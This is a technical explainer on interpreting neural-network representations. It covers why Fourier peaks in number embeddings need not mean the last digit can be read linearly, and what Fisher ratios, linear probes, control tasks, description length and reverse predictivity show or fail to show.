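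| B | Standard deviation within a class (averages are 5 apart) | Power at period 10 relative to neighboring frequencies | Best possible linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.87 | 2.8 million | 100% |
| 5 | 144 | 100 | at most 10.9% |
| 31 | 895 | 2.6 | at most 11.0% |
| 50 | 1,443 | 1 (no peak) | at most 10.9% |

No reader can recover the last digit at B = 5, but at B = 50 every number has its own value, so a more flexible reader could recover the digit by applying a wave of the right period.

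### Why direction matters

The classes overlap only because both terms lie along the same line. If we put them on separate axes, each number n has the embedding (5·(n mod 10), 5·⌊n/10⌋). A linear classifier can then classify every number correctly using only the first entry, however large we make the second.

The one-line and two-axis versions have exactly the same power at every frequency above zero. The last-digit term repeats every ten numbers, so all its power is at multiples of 1/10. The other term has no power at those frequencies, because its average is the same in every class. Each frequency gets its power from only one term, so the total is the same whether or not the terms share an axis. Someone who had only the two spectra could not tell which set of embeddings allows perfect classification and which allows at most 10.9%.

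In the paper's proof, A and B are plain numbers, and the whole example lies on one line. In their blog post summarizing the work, Fu and colleagues mistakenly describe A and B as vectors and say that the two terms "live on independent axes", but the example would not work if they did.

### The Fisher ratio

To measure how well a single direction separates the classes, Fu and colleagues use a ratio that comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher's work on classification in 1936. It compares the between-class scatter with the within-class scatter along a direction v, and takes the best direction:

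λ_max(S_W⁻¹S_B) = max over v of (vᵀS_B v) / (vᵀS_W v)

The left-hand side is the largest eigenvalue of S_W⁻¹S_B, which equals this maximum. The one-line example has only one direction, and the ratio is 275 for B = 0.03 but about 0.01 for B = 5.

The Fisher ratio has an advantage over Φ_T for comparing models because it stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the embeddings. For example, doubling every embedding leaves the Fisher ratio unchanged but quadruples Φ_T, even though a linear classifier can undo the doubling by halving its weights.

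The power at period T limits the ratio from both sides:

Φ_T / (N·(T − 1)·λ_max(S_W)) ≤ λ_max(S_W⁻¹S_B) ≤ Φ_T / (N·λ_min(S_W))

Here λ_max(S_W) and λ_min(S_W) are the largest and smallest within-class scatter along any direction. The upper bound holds because no direction can have more between-class scatter than the total, Φ_T/N, or less within-class scatter than λ_min(S_W). The lower bound holds because the T differences μ_r − μ add up to zero, so they span at most T − 1 dimensions. Some direction must then have at least 1/(T − 1) of the total between-class scatter, and the within-class scatter along it is at most λ_max(S_W).

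The upper bound is (T − 1)·cond(S_W) times the lower one, where the *condition number* cond(S_W) is λ_max(S_W)/λ_min(S_W). If the members of a class scatter equally in all directions, the condition number is 1, and for last digits the bounds are a factor of nine apart. We can then learn quite a lot about the ratio from the spectrum, which also gives the total within-class scatter. In the 12-layer LSTM that Fu and colleagues trained, the condition number is 8,569, so the bounds are a factor of about 77,000 apart and we can learn almost nothing about the ratio from the peak.

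A high condition number allows the classes to overlap but doesn't mean that they do. The one-line example has a condition number of 1, since a line has only one direction, yet its classes can't be told apart at B = 5. In the two-axis version, the first entry has no within-class scatter, so the condition number is infinite and the classes separate perfectly. Separability depends on whether the class averages differ along directions where members of the same class vary a lot or barely vary.

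The ratio is also awkward to measure on real embeddings. S_W has an inverse only if the embeddings have at most N − T dimensions. For last digits that limit is 990, but the embeddings here have 1,024 dimensions, so at least 34 directions have no within-class scatter among these 1,000 numbers. Fu and colleagues note that one can first project the embeddings into at most 990 dimensions. But with almost as many dimensions as numbers, some direction will separate the classes well by chance, and the ratio is computed on the same numbers used to find that direction. The ratio is therefore better for comparing models processed in the same way than for predicting how a probe will do on new numbers.

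### One good direction is not enough for ten classes

Even an infinite Fisher ratio doesn't guarantee that a probe can read the last digit. In the earlier example, embeddings equal 1 for multiples of ten and 0 for all other numbers, so a classifier can get at most 20% of the last digits right. One class average is 1 and the other nine are 0, so Tr(S_B) is 0.09 and Φ_10 is 90. Every embedding equals its class average, so there is no within-class scatter and the ratio is infinite.

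The largest eigenvalue describes only the best direction, which may separate just one class from the rest. With ten classes, S_W⁻¹S_B can have up to nine nonzero eigenvalues, and Fu and colleagues plot several of them for some of their models. But the number of nonzero eigenvalues doesn't determine whether the classes are separable either. The one-line example with B = 0.03 has only one, yet it allows perfect classification because ten classes can lie side by side on a line.

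A more informative measure is the gap between the two closest class averages relative to the spread within the classes. Neighboring averages are 5.8 standard deviations apart for B = 0.03, but only 0.03 standard deviations apart for B = 5. In the example with multiples of ten, the gap between any two digits from 1 to 9 is zero, so the problem is immediately visible.

### What happens when there is no power at all

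In the necessity half of the theorem, Fu and colleagues correctly start from the fact that all class averages coincide if Φ_T is zero. They then conclude that no linear probe can classify the numbers above chance, which doesn't follow, as a small example shows.

Suppose each number from 0 to 7 is represented by a single value. The four even numbers have the value 0, the number 1 has the value −3, and 3, 5 and 7 have the value 1. The even and odd groups both average 0, so the power at period 2 is zero. But a classifier that labels every value above 0.5 as odd gets seven of the eight numbers right, missing only the number 1.

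Logistic regression, the usual way of training a linear probe, would not find this rule. It computes a score wx + b for each number and turns it into a probability p that the number is odd. It then adjusts w and b to minimize the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, added up over all numbers. The slope of the loss with respect to w is the sum of (p − y)x over all numbers, where y is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. If w and b are both 0, every p is ½, so this slope is half the sum of the even numbers' values minus half the sum of the odd numbers' values, which is zero. The slope with respect to b is also zero, because there are equally many odd and even numbers. The loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so this flat point is its minimum. Training therefore ends with a probe that gives every number a 50% chance of being odd.

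The rule that gets seven answers right needs a positive w. A positive w improves the loss for 3, 5 and 7, but it puts the number 1 three times as far on the wrong side, and the added loss for 1 outweighs those gains. Accuracy doesn't have this problem because it counts a bad miss the same as a near miss.

*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from representations, proves that all class averages are equal if and only if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. The proof that equal averages rule out any improvement is short. A linear score averaged over a class equals the score at the class average. By Jensen's inequality, a convex loss averaged over the class is at least the loss at that average score. So if all the class averages are equal, the predictor can do no better than giving every input the same score.

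He, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about ranking in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They study whether shared medical-image embeddings reveal patients' private attributes, measured by the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. Even when the groups have equal averages, this probability can differ from 50% for some linear scores. In the example with eight numbers, ranking by x puts a random odd number above a random even one 75% of the time. But a logistic probe trained to its optimum on the same data gives every number the same score and gets exactly 50%.

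So the necessity half holds for the training loss of a logistic probe, the main kind of probe Fu and colleagues used, but not for the accuracy of the best linear classifier. This rarely matters in practice, because the class averages of real embeddings are never exactly equal.

Classes can be linearly separable without a *visible* peak in the spectrum, and reading the theorem as requiring one would be a more serious mistake. If we shrink the first entry in the two-axis example from 5·(n mod 10) to 0.005·(n mod 10) and leave the second unchanged, Φ_10 falls from 206,250 to about 0.2. The power at period 10 is then a ten-thousandth of the power at neighboring frequencies, so the spectrum has a dip there instead of a peak. But the first entry still separates the ten classes perfectly, and a linear classifier only has to use larger weights. Lampinen and colleagues found the same problem with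 principal components, where a feature with little variance was easy to miss but still determined an output.

### Three networks with the same peaks

Fu and colleagues tested whether such overlap occurs in trained networks by training a transformer, an LSTM and Gated DeltaNet on the same text. Gated DeltaNet is a recent recurrent network that updates its memory by a linear rule. All three used the Llama 3 tokenizer and were trained on one pass through about 9.4 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

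All three developed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The probes gave very different results:

| Network | Parameters | κ for odd or even | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 320 million | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 318 million | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM | 232 million | about chance | about chance |

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its Fisher ratio was about a hundred times smaller. Its class averages were far apart in absolute terms, but numbers with the same last digit also varied widely along the directions separating those averages, much as in the one-line example with a large B.

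The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the LSTM has 101 million parameters outside its embeddings and the transformer has 189 million. The LSTM was also the only one of the three models in the table trained with AdamW, a common variant of the Adam optimizer, while the other two used Muon. But the optimizer can't explain the gap, since the transformer and Gated DeltaNet still reached κ values of 72% and 70% for the last digit when trained with AdamW.

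The difference in size is harder to dismiss. Fu and colleagues found that a 4-layer LSTM performed the same as the 12-layer one, and concluded that the architecture caused the failure, not a lack of capacity. But the 12-layer LSTM was already at chance, so a smaller one could hardly have done worse, and the result doesn't show how an even larger one would perform. Their better evidence is that the 12-layer LSTM partly separates the classes once it has residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged.

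Whatever the cause, the LSTM is stronger evidence against relying on peaks than the constructed examples, which show only that such embeddings are possible.

### What this means for earlier studies of spectra

Fu and colleagues write that several studies, including those by Nanda and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, inspected Fourier spectra and concluded that models had learned modular structure. They are right that a spectrum alone doesn't support this conclusion, but their criticism of these two studies is too strong, because both also ran interventions.

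Classes can't overlap in the embeddings that Nanda and colleagues examined. Their network for addition mod 113 has one token per residue, so each class has a single member and no within-class scatter.

Scatter can appear later in that network, where 113 pairs of inputs share each correct answer. Nanda and colleagues also checked this stage by projecting the activity of the multilayer perceptron onto the ten directions that determine the logits. They found that a single wave in a + b explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance along each direction. Such a wave has the same value for all pairs with the same answer, so at least 93% of the variance is between classes and the Fisher ratio is at least 13. When they removed these ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

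For GPT-2-XL, the main model that Zhou and colleagues studied, the inference from peaks to readable digits is correct, since Fu and colleagues' last-digit probes were nearly perfect on it and seven other pretrained models. Zhou and colleagues' filtering experiments also produced the expected kinds of errors. When they removed short-period waves from the attention outputs, the model made errors of less than 6, as if it still represented the answer's approximate size but not its last digit.

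Their evidence was weaker for GPT-J and Phi-2, which they prompted with a few worked examples instead of fine-tuning. They inferred that these models add with Fourier features from peaks in the layers' outputs and from errors that were mostly multiples of 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) later ran a causal test on GPT-J in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They also began with peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, then replaced the model's hidden vector for a number with a reconstruction built from a straight line and four waves. The reconstruction restored most of the original vector's effect on the answer. A reconstruction fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not, so the flexibility of the fit alone doesn't explain the result.

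*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* avoids the problem differently, by testing digit probes on held-out numbers and then altering the model's internal representations of the digits.

The theorem is therefore consistent with the main findings of these studies, but it undermines claims based on a spectrum alone, such as the suggestion that a new model has learned decimal structure because its number embeddings have the familiar peaks. Even a probe that succeeds where the spectrum is ambiguous doesn't show how the network computes its answers. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) shows that small networks trained on modular addition can learn either of two quite different algorithms, depending on their width and how strongly they use attention.

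## What a linear probe's score establishes

Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to read the last digit from embeddings, because a spectrum can't show whether the digit is readable. A high score on held-out numbers shows that a linear map can recover the digit from embeddings it wasn't trained on. Probes also do well on some networks with random weights, so a high score doesn't show that the network learned to represent the digit. A low score doesn't show that the digit is missing, because a network can store it in a form that a linear map can't recover.

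### Fitting a probe step by step

The researcher freezes the network, so that training the probe can't change the representations, and collects one vector and one label per example. For number embeddings, this means looking up 1,000 vectors and labeling each with the last digit of its number. For deeper layers, the researcher runs texts through the network and records the hidden vector at a chosen layer and token.

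After setting some examples aside for testing, the researcher fits the probe to the rest. A logistic probe has a weight vector w_r and a constant b_r for each class r, and turns them into probabilities:

p(r | x) = exp(w_r·x + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s·x + b_s)

Fitting means finding the weights that minimize

−Σ_i log p(y_i | x_i) + λ Σ_r ‖w_r‖²

where y_i is the correct label for the vector x_i. The sum over examples is the usual loss. The other term penalizes large weights, which is called *regularization*, and λ sets its strength. A careful researcher chooses λ using only the training examples, because otherwise the test examples have already influenced the probe.

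The last step is to score the probe on the test examples. Fu and colleagues averaged κ over 30 runs, with ten splits of the numbers for each of three random seeds. A probe that guesses the last digits of 1,000 numbers at random gets about 100 right, give or take 9 or 10, so chance can move κ a percentage point or two away from zero.

### Why training accuracy is empty

A ten-class probe on embeddings with 1,024 entries has 10,250 parameters, and here it has only 900 training examples. It can fit any set of labels. The 1,000 embeddings, training and test together, form the rows of a matrix E. If no embedding is a weighted sum of the others, which is almost always true when the entries contain some noise, the equation Ew = y has a solution for every list y of 1,000 target values. If the target is 1 for numbers ending in 7 and 0 for the rest, the solution w separates the numbers ending in 7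 from the others. Ten such solutions, one per digit, classify every number correctly, and the same method would work with shuffled labels.

Even with twice as many training examples as parameters, a linear probe can perfectly fit many arbitrary labelings. In 1,024 dimensions, a linear classifier with a constant term can separate half of all possible two-way labelings of 2,050 points, as long as no 1,025 of the points lie on the same hyperplane.

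Linear probes often score perfectly on their training data. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained probes for 148 visual concepts on image-model activations that had far more dimensions than there were examples, and every concept was perfectly separable on the training data. In *RAPTOR* (2026), a linear classifier reached zero training error in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and text dataset.

Held-out numbers are a real test of the probe. When training penalizes squared weights, each fitted weight vector is a weighted sum of training embeddings. The score for a new number therefore depends only on the dot products of its embedding with the training embeddings, and the probe can beat guessing only if those dot products depend on the new number's last digit.

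### Random labels as a control

Held-out sentences are a weaker safeguard against memorization when a probe labels individual words, because the same words appear in both the training and test sentences. A part-of-speech probe could memorize that "table" is usually a noun and label most occurrences correctly without using anything in the representation except the word's identity.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this capacity to memorize. In their *control task*, every distinct word gets a random part-of-speech tag and keeps it in every sentence. The *selectivity* of a probe is

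selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested it on ELMo, a 2018 LSTM language model. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The hidden layer added almost no accuracy on the real task but a lot of capacity to memorize. Shrinking it from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularize a probe, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

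Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points, against 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may have been more accurate on the first layer only because it made individual words easier to tell apart.

This control adds nothing for number embeddings, because a held-out number's random label has no connection to the labels of the training numbers. Every probe therefore gets about 10% on the control task, and selectivity is accuracy minus chance, which κ already measures.

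The control task has drawn two main criticisms. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task doesn't resemble language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the ideal model just memorizes a list. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method, which extracts a property by prompting the model, reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags. The method had the worst selectivity of those tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested that it was the least able to learn a task by itself. The paper's explanation is that accuracy on random labels doesn't depend only on the probe, because a representation that makes word identity easy to read makes the control task easy for any probe.

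### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. Imagine a sender who has the vectors and the labels and a receiver who has only the vectors. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. In the *online code*, the sender transmits a small first block of t₁ labels without any model. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K classes, the total length is

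L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in the next block)

where p_i is the probability from the probe trained on the blocks sent so far. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the vectors, the probe finds it early and the later blocks are cheap. In the other version, the *variational code*, the sender transmits the probe's weights explicitly and pays for their precision. The two versions gave similar results.

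Description length and accuracy gave opposite results on ELMo's embedding layer. A probe reached 93.7% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on random ones, but the variational code needed 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones. Accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order in eight of ten probe settings, and description length did so in none.

Accuracy correctly shows that the random tags are more predictable than the real tags from the embedding layer's vectors. The layer has one fixed vector per word, so no probe can distinguish the noun "love" from the verb, and this limits accuracy on the real tags. The random tags depend only on the word, so they have no such limit. Description length shows that predicting the random tags takes a bigger model or more data.

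### What a representation adds to a baseline

A common control compares a probe on a hidden layer with a probe on something simpler, such as a static embedding of the word. Subtracting the two scores can mislead if the hidden layer has gained some information and lost some. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore give the second probe both the baseline and the hidden vector. They build on the usable information of Xu and colleagues, which counts only what a chosen family V of predictors can extract. The uncertainty that remains about a label Y after seeing R is

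H_V(Y | R) = min over f in V of E[−log f(Y | R)]

and the information that a representation φ adds to a baseline B is

I_V(φ → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ)

The researcher trains one probe on B joined to φ and another on B joined to a string of zeros, then takes the difference between their losses.

In ELMo, subtracting the word embedding's probe score from each layer's score gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the embedding for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. When both probes had access to the word embedding, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the apparent difference between the layers came from the second layer losing information that was already in the word embedding. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers, but the part not available from the embedding persisted.

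### What current practice keeps

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks, which use random labels, and selectivity as the check on probe accuracy. Newer work also designs controls for the shortcut a particular probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

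The paper measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random success above a random failure. The real probes beat the shuffled-label controls by 0.284 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must use information besides position.

Conditional probing accounts for a known source of information more directly than a control task does. Description length helps when the amount of data or effort matters, but Hewitt and colleagues argue that sample efficiency shouldn't count when the question is only whether a linear map can recover a property from a representation.

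### Probes that survive a change of axes

Researchers tend to prefer linear probes because a linear map can't do much of the work itself. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a different reason, which starts from two networks with identical outputs. Let γ(x) be the last hidden vector of one network and Λ the matrix that turns it into logits, and let γ*(x) and Λ* be their counterparts in the other. If Λ*γ*(x) = Λγ(x) for every input, the hidden vectors span the whole space and both matrices have full rank, then

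γ*(x) = Mγ(x)

for a single invertible matrix M. If the readout also has constants, the two sets of vectors can differ by a shift as well, which makes the change *affine*.

Lee and Kondor conclude that a family of probes should be stable under affine changes. If one probe in the family reads a property in one network, another should give the same scores in the other network. Linear probes with a constant term meet this condition because their weights and constant can compensate for M and the shift. Probes that read only one neuron do not, as the rotated-neuron example showed.

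Lee and Kondor then prove that if the family must also be a finite-dimensional linear space, only polynomials up to a fixed degree satisfy this requirement. Linear probes are the degree-1 case. A degree-2 probe also includes products of entries and would need 525,825 coefficients for a vector with 1,024 entries, so they instead multiply a few pairs of linear readings. On a task that depends on whether two tokens agree, a single product raised AUROC by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points over a linear probe across several sizes of the Pythia language model.

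The stability requirement is reasonable, but the theorem is less restrictive in practice than it sounds. The derivation of the symmetry covers only the last hidden layer, where the readout is linear. Networks with 64 hidden units are also stable under affine changes, because their first layer can absorb the changes. The theorem excludes them only because adding two of them generally gives a network with 128 hidden units, so they don't form a linear space. Someone who just wants a small probe can reject the linear-space condition.

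Regularization can also make a probe's score depend on the scale of the vectors. If we divide every vector by ten, the same predictions need weights ten times as large, and an L2 penalty on those weights grows a hundredfold. The fitted probe can therefore do worse, even though weights that give the original predictions still exist. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists regularization, the optimizer, early stopping, class balance and the train-test split among the choices that affect a probe's score.

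*Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (Chandrasekhar and Melnyk, 2026) uses random directions that never change to track a network during training without refitting a probe. Any change in what these directions show must come from the network. In a network that estimates the orientation of surfaces in photographs, the fixed directions became more informative about which pixels the finished network would get wrong, but they explained only about 6% of the variation.

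### Probes on networks with random weights

An untrained network is another baseline. Voita and Titov replaced every weight above ELMo's embedding layer with random matrices. The probe's part-of-speech accuracy was 91.3% on the embeddings alone, 95.7% on the random layers and 97.8% on the first trained layer. Most of the improvement over the embeddings therefore required only mixing in the neighboring words, which the layers above do even without training.

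Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why random networks can do so well. Suppose a property z(x) equals an average, over infinitely many random features ψ of the input, of each feature times some coefficient β. A network with d random features can approximate that average with a sample:

z(x) ≈ (1/d) Σ_i β_i ψ_i(x)

This is a linear readout of the d features, and its expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. With enough random features, a linear map can therefore read any sufficiently smooth property of the input as accurately as desired.

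The argument proves that a good readout exists, but a probe may not find it from limited data. For example, a thousand random number-token embeddings in 1,024 dimensions allow a perfect readout of the last digit, because the equation Ew = y has a solution, but a probe trained on 900 of them does no better than guessing on the other 100. Random weights can plausibly explain a probe's success only when similar inputs already have something in common, as images or sentences do. They can't explain why probes succeed on a trained transformer's number embeddings.

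Kutluozen and colleagues built a simulation to see how learned probes perform on smoother inputs. They drew points from a square, passed each point's two coordinates through 256 random cosine waves, and fed the results to a small ReLU network. Some copies of the network had random weights, and others were trained to output the coordinates. Once the networks were about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both coordinates almost perfectly from the random copies as well as the trained ones.

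### Measuring how much of the representation a property occupies

The random and trained copies differ in what else their vectors contain. Kutluozen and colleagues call a network a *linear world model* of a set of factors if its vectors are a linear function of those factors plus a small remainder. They propose three tests for this.

*Reverse predictivity*, written R²_rev, is the share of the vector's variance that a linear function of the factors explains. Lampinen and colleagues used the same measure for single features, and here it covers several factors at once. If two factors each have their own axis with variance 1, and 198 unrelated axes also have variance 1, a probe recovers both factors perfectly, but R²_rev is only 2/200, or 1%.

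A representation with many sizable dimensions can't score high with only a few factors. The score therefore has a ceiling. If r is the number of independent factors and λ_1, λ_2 and so on are the variances along the vector's principal components, from largest to smallest, then

R²_rev ≤ C_r = (λ_1 + … + λ_r) / (λ_1 + … + λ_d)

The ratio R²_rev/C_r is the share of the attainable variance that the factors take up.

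*Spectral concentration* tests whether the factors occupy the leading principal components. Researchers rescale the top r components to equal variance, then measure the average share of each component's variance that a linear function of the factors explains. For the remaining test, *transfer*, they train a probe under one condition and test it under another.

In the simulation with 1,024 units, the probe's own (*forward*) R² was 1.000 for copies trained with and without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. But R²_rev was 0.99 with weight decay and 0.78 without it, and leveled off near 0.2 for random copies. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay raises R²_rev because reading a factor from a low-variance direction takes large weights. The other two tests worked less well at this width. Random copies scored 0.71 on spectral concentration, and a probe trained near the center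 of the square still reached an R² of 0.89 farther out.

### A trained vision model between the two extremes

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer trained without labels, on cartoon scenes with four people and two animals. The factors were the 12 coordinates of these figures' positions. Each scene existed in two styles, AquaWorld and WestWorld, with the same layout.

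| Measure | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², fixed penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², tuned penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Share of attainable variance (AquaWorld) | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with true position, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true position, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

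The correlations come from the average over image patches, and the other rows from the model's summary vector.

The two forward rows show how much the choice of penalty can affect a probe's score. Features from the random network had 14 to 29 times less variance than those from the trained network, so the fixed penalty restricted their probe much more. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation doubled the random network's score and barely changed the trained network's. Reporting only the fixed-penalty result would have greatly overstated what training contributed.

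The reverse measures separate the networks more clearly, but even in the trained one, these positions account for only about a third of the attainable variance. Kutluozen and colleagues place the trained network between a random feature map and a linear world model.

The researchers regard the style test as the strongest sign of learned structure. The trained and random networks both did worse in the new style, but the gap between their correlations stayed nearly the same, at 0.41 within a style and 0.42 across styles. But correlation ignores errors of scale. After the researchers rescaled the predictions for the new style, the probe on the trained network's summary vector explained 16% of the variance in one direction of transfer and 31% in the other, compared with 1% to 2% for random weights. The result also varies between models. For the image-and-text model CLIP, the correlation across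 styles was 0.34 with trained weights and 0.31 with random ones.

A linear probe on the raw images, shrunk to a 32-by-32 grid of pixels, reached a forward R² of 0.995, higher than DINOv3's. The positions also accounted for 42% of the attainable variance in the pixels, compared with 31% in DINOv3 when averaged over both styles. High scores on these measures are therefore not evidence that a network computed anything, because its input may already score higher.

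On simple images, a random network can even score higher than a trained one. On dSprites, which shows one plain shape on an empty background, R²_rev was 0.61 for a random DINOv3 and 0.09 for the trained one. Position and size account for much of the variation in such images, and they still do in the representations of a random network that stays close to its input. Encoding the factors differently also changed which network scored higher for two of six combinations of model and dataset.

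### Why this standard is stricter than usability

Kutluozen and colleagues caution that a low score rules out only a linear code that dominates the variance. A network can store a factor in a few rarely active directions, in directions with little variance, or along a curve, and still use it, as Lampinen and colleagues' network did with its hard feature.

Larger models illustrate the same point. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 tested, forward R² on the cartoon scenes rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while R²_rev fell from 0.257 to 0.169. Positions were easier to read from the larger model, but it also represented more of everything else, so its lower R²_rev is not a reason to call it less useful.

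For last digits, reverse predictivity turns out to be a familiar quantity. The best prediction of a number's embedding from its last digit is the average embedding of its class, so

R²_rev = Tr(S_B) / (Tr(S_B) + Tr(S_W))

Fu and colleagues proved identities that make R²_rev equal to the power at period 10 divided by the total power at all frequencies above zero. Like the spectrum, it therefore can't show whether a linear classifier can read the digits. In the earlier example with A = B = 5, R²_rev is about 1% both for the one-line version, where the digits are unreadable, and for the two-axis version, where a linear classifier reads them all.

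The probe's score on held-out data is the better guide to whether a later layer could read the digit. Reverse predictivity is more useful for judging whether the digit is among the main things the embeddings represent.

### Codes that a linear probe misses

A low probe score can mean that the researcher chose the wrong label. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black versus white pieces reached only 62% to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours" from the viewpoint of the player to move. A piece's color depends on both whose piece it is and whose turn it is. A linear map can't combine these two readings, but a degree-2 probe could by multiplying them.

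Circular codes cause a similar problem. Suppose the embeddings of the ten digits are evenly spaced around a circle in numerical order. A ten-class linear probe can identify every digit, because each point has its largest dot product with its own direction. But a linear regression that predicts the digit's value has an R² of at most 0.63, since the value jumps from 9 back to 0 between neighboring points. A linear probe for odd versus even has only two classes to separate, but a straight line through the circle classifies at most six of the ten digits correctly.

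Kutluozen and colleagues saw the same effect with hue, which also wraps around. Their linear predictions bent away from the true values at both ends of the scale. The usual remedy is to predict the sine and cosine of the angle instead of the value itself. Levy and Geva's circular digit probes do this, then output the nearest digit on the circle.

*Superposition* is harder to deal with. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. For example, three on-or-off features can share a plane if their directions are 120° apart. When at most one feature is on, a linear probe can identify which one. But the three directions add to zero, so the vector is the same when all three are on as when all are off. No probe, linear or nonlinear, can separate the two cases, even though the vector is a linear function of the features.

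Some newer probes look for a whole shape instead of one direction. *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues, 2026) considers properties that are functions, such as a belief that assigns a probability to every possible location. Its *linear field probe* gives each location a point in activation space, and together these points form a shape. The paper proves that the geometry of this shape determines which functions of the belief a linear map can read.

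Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, lets the probe choose its own target. For a known quantity z, such as a release year, the *Manifold Probe* searches for both a smooth function f and a linear readout of the vector x that match as closely as possible:

minimize Σ_i (f(z_i) − w·x_i − b)² + penalties on large w and on sharp bends in f

The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, because otherwise setting everything to zero would give a perfect match. The probe then finds a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Regressing the vectors on these functions gives the curve or surface that the quantity traces in activation space.

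Modell applied the Manifold Probe to Llama 2-7b with 29,503 songs, movies and books from 1950 to 2020. An ordinary probe had already shown that the year is linearly readable. The Manifold Probe found further functions of the year, which together roughly separate the decades. Adding points on the fitted curve to the hidden vectors shifted the model's answers toward chosen years. With 17,381 places in the United States, the probe found functions that single out many individual states, and its best function was more predictable than latitude or longitude.

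This flexibility requires data. Modell estimates that large current models may need tens of thousands of examples, and recommends reducing the dimension with principal components when there are fewer. The 1,000 number embeddings are far fewer than that, but discarding low-variance components could remove the direction that carries the last digit.

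## Structure inherited from word statistics

A successful probe shows that a property can be read from a network's vectors, but the property may be there mostly because of word statistics in the training text. People write 100 more often than 97, and they mention June more often near July than near December. A network that learns these patterns can end up with peaks in its vectors for numbers, circles for months and rough maps for places, without computing anything further about them.

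### Round numbers and the frequency list

*Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) analyzed more than 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus and identified four main factors that affect how often a number is used, including its magnitude. *Rounding and magnitude*, which covers every number in two large English corpora, reports that writers favor round numbers most strongly when the numbers are large.

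A simple model shows how this habit produces several peaks at once. Suppose all numbers are equally frequent, except that numbers ending in 5 get a bonus of 1 and multiples of ten get a bonus of 3. The fives lie halfway between the tens, so the two bonuses add at periods 5 and 2.5, where the amplitude is proportional to 3 + 1 = 4, and partly cancel at periods 10, 3.33 and 2, where it is proportional to 3 − 1 = 2. Power is the square of amplitude, so the peaks at periods 5 and 2.5 are four times as high as the other three, and the spectrum is zero between the peaks.

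The pattern can enter the embeddings because a language model has to predict frequent tokens more often. In the models that Fu and colleagues trained, the logit for the number n is the dot product of the last hidden vector h with the embedding e(n). If a model ignored the context, h would always be the same, and giving each number its correct probability p_n would require

h·e(n) = log p_n + constant

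The embeddings would then contain the logarithm of the frequency list, including its peaks, along one direction. A real model's hidden vector varies with the context, but on average it still has to make frequent numbers more probable than rare ones.

The LSTM whose probes stayed at chance seems to have learned little more than how often each number appears in text. Fu and colleagues note that its spectrum closely resembles that of the frequency list. The peaks also survived in a transformer retrained on text in which every number was replaced with a random draw from that list. So the peaks are evidence about which numbers people write, and would appear even if the model had learned nothing about decimal digits.

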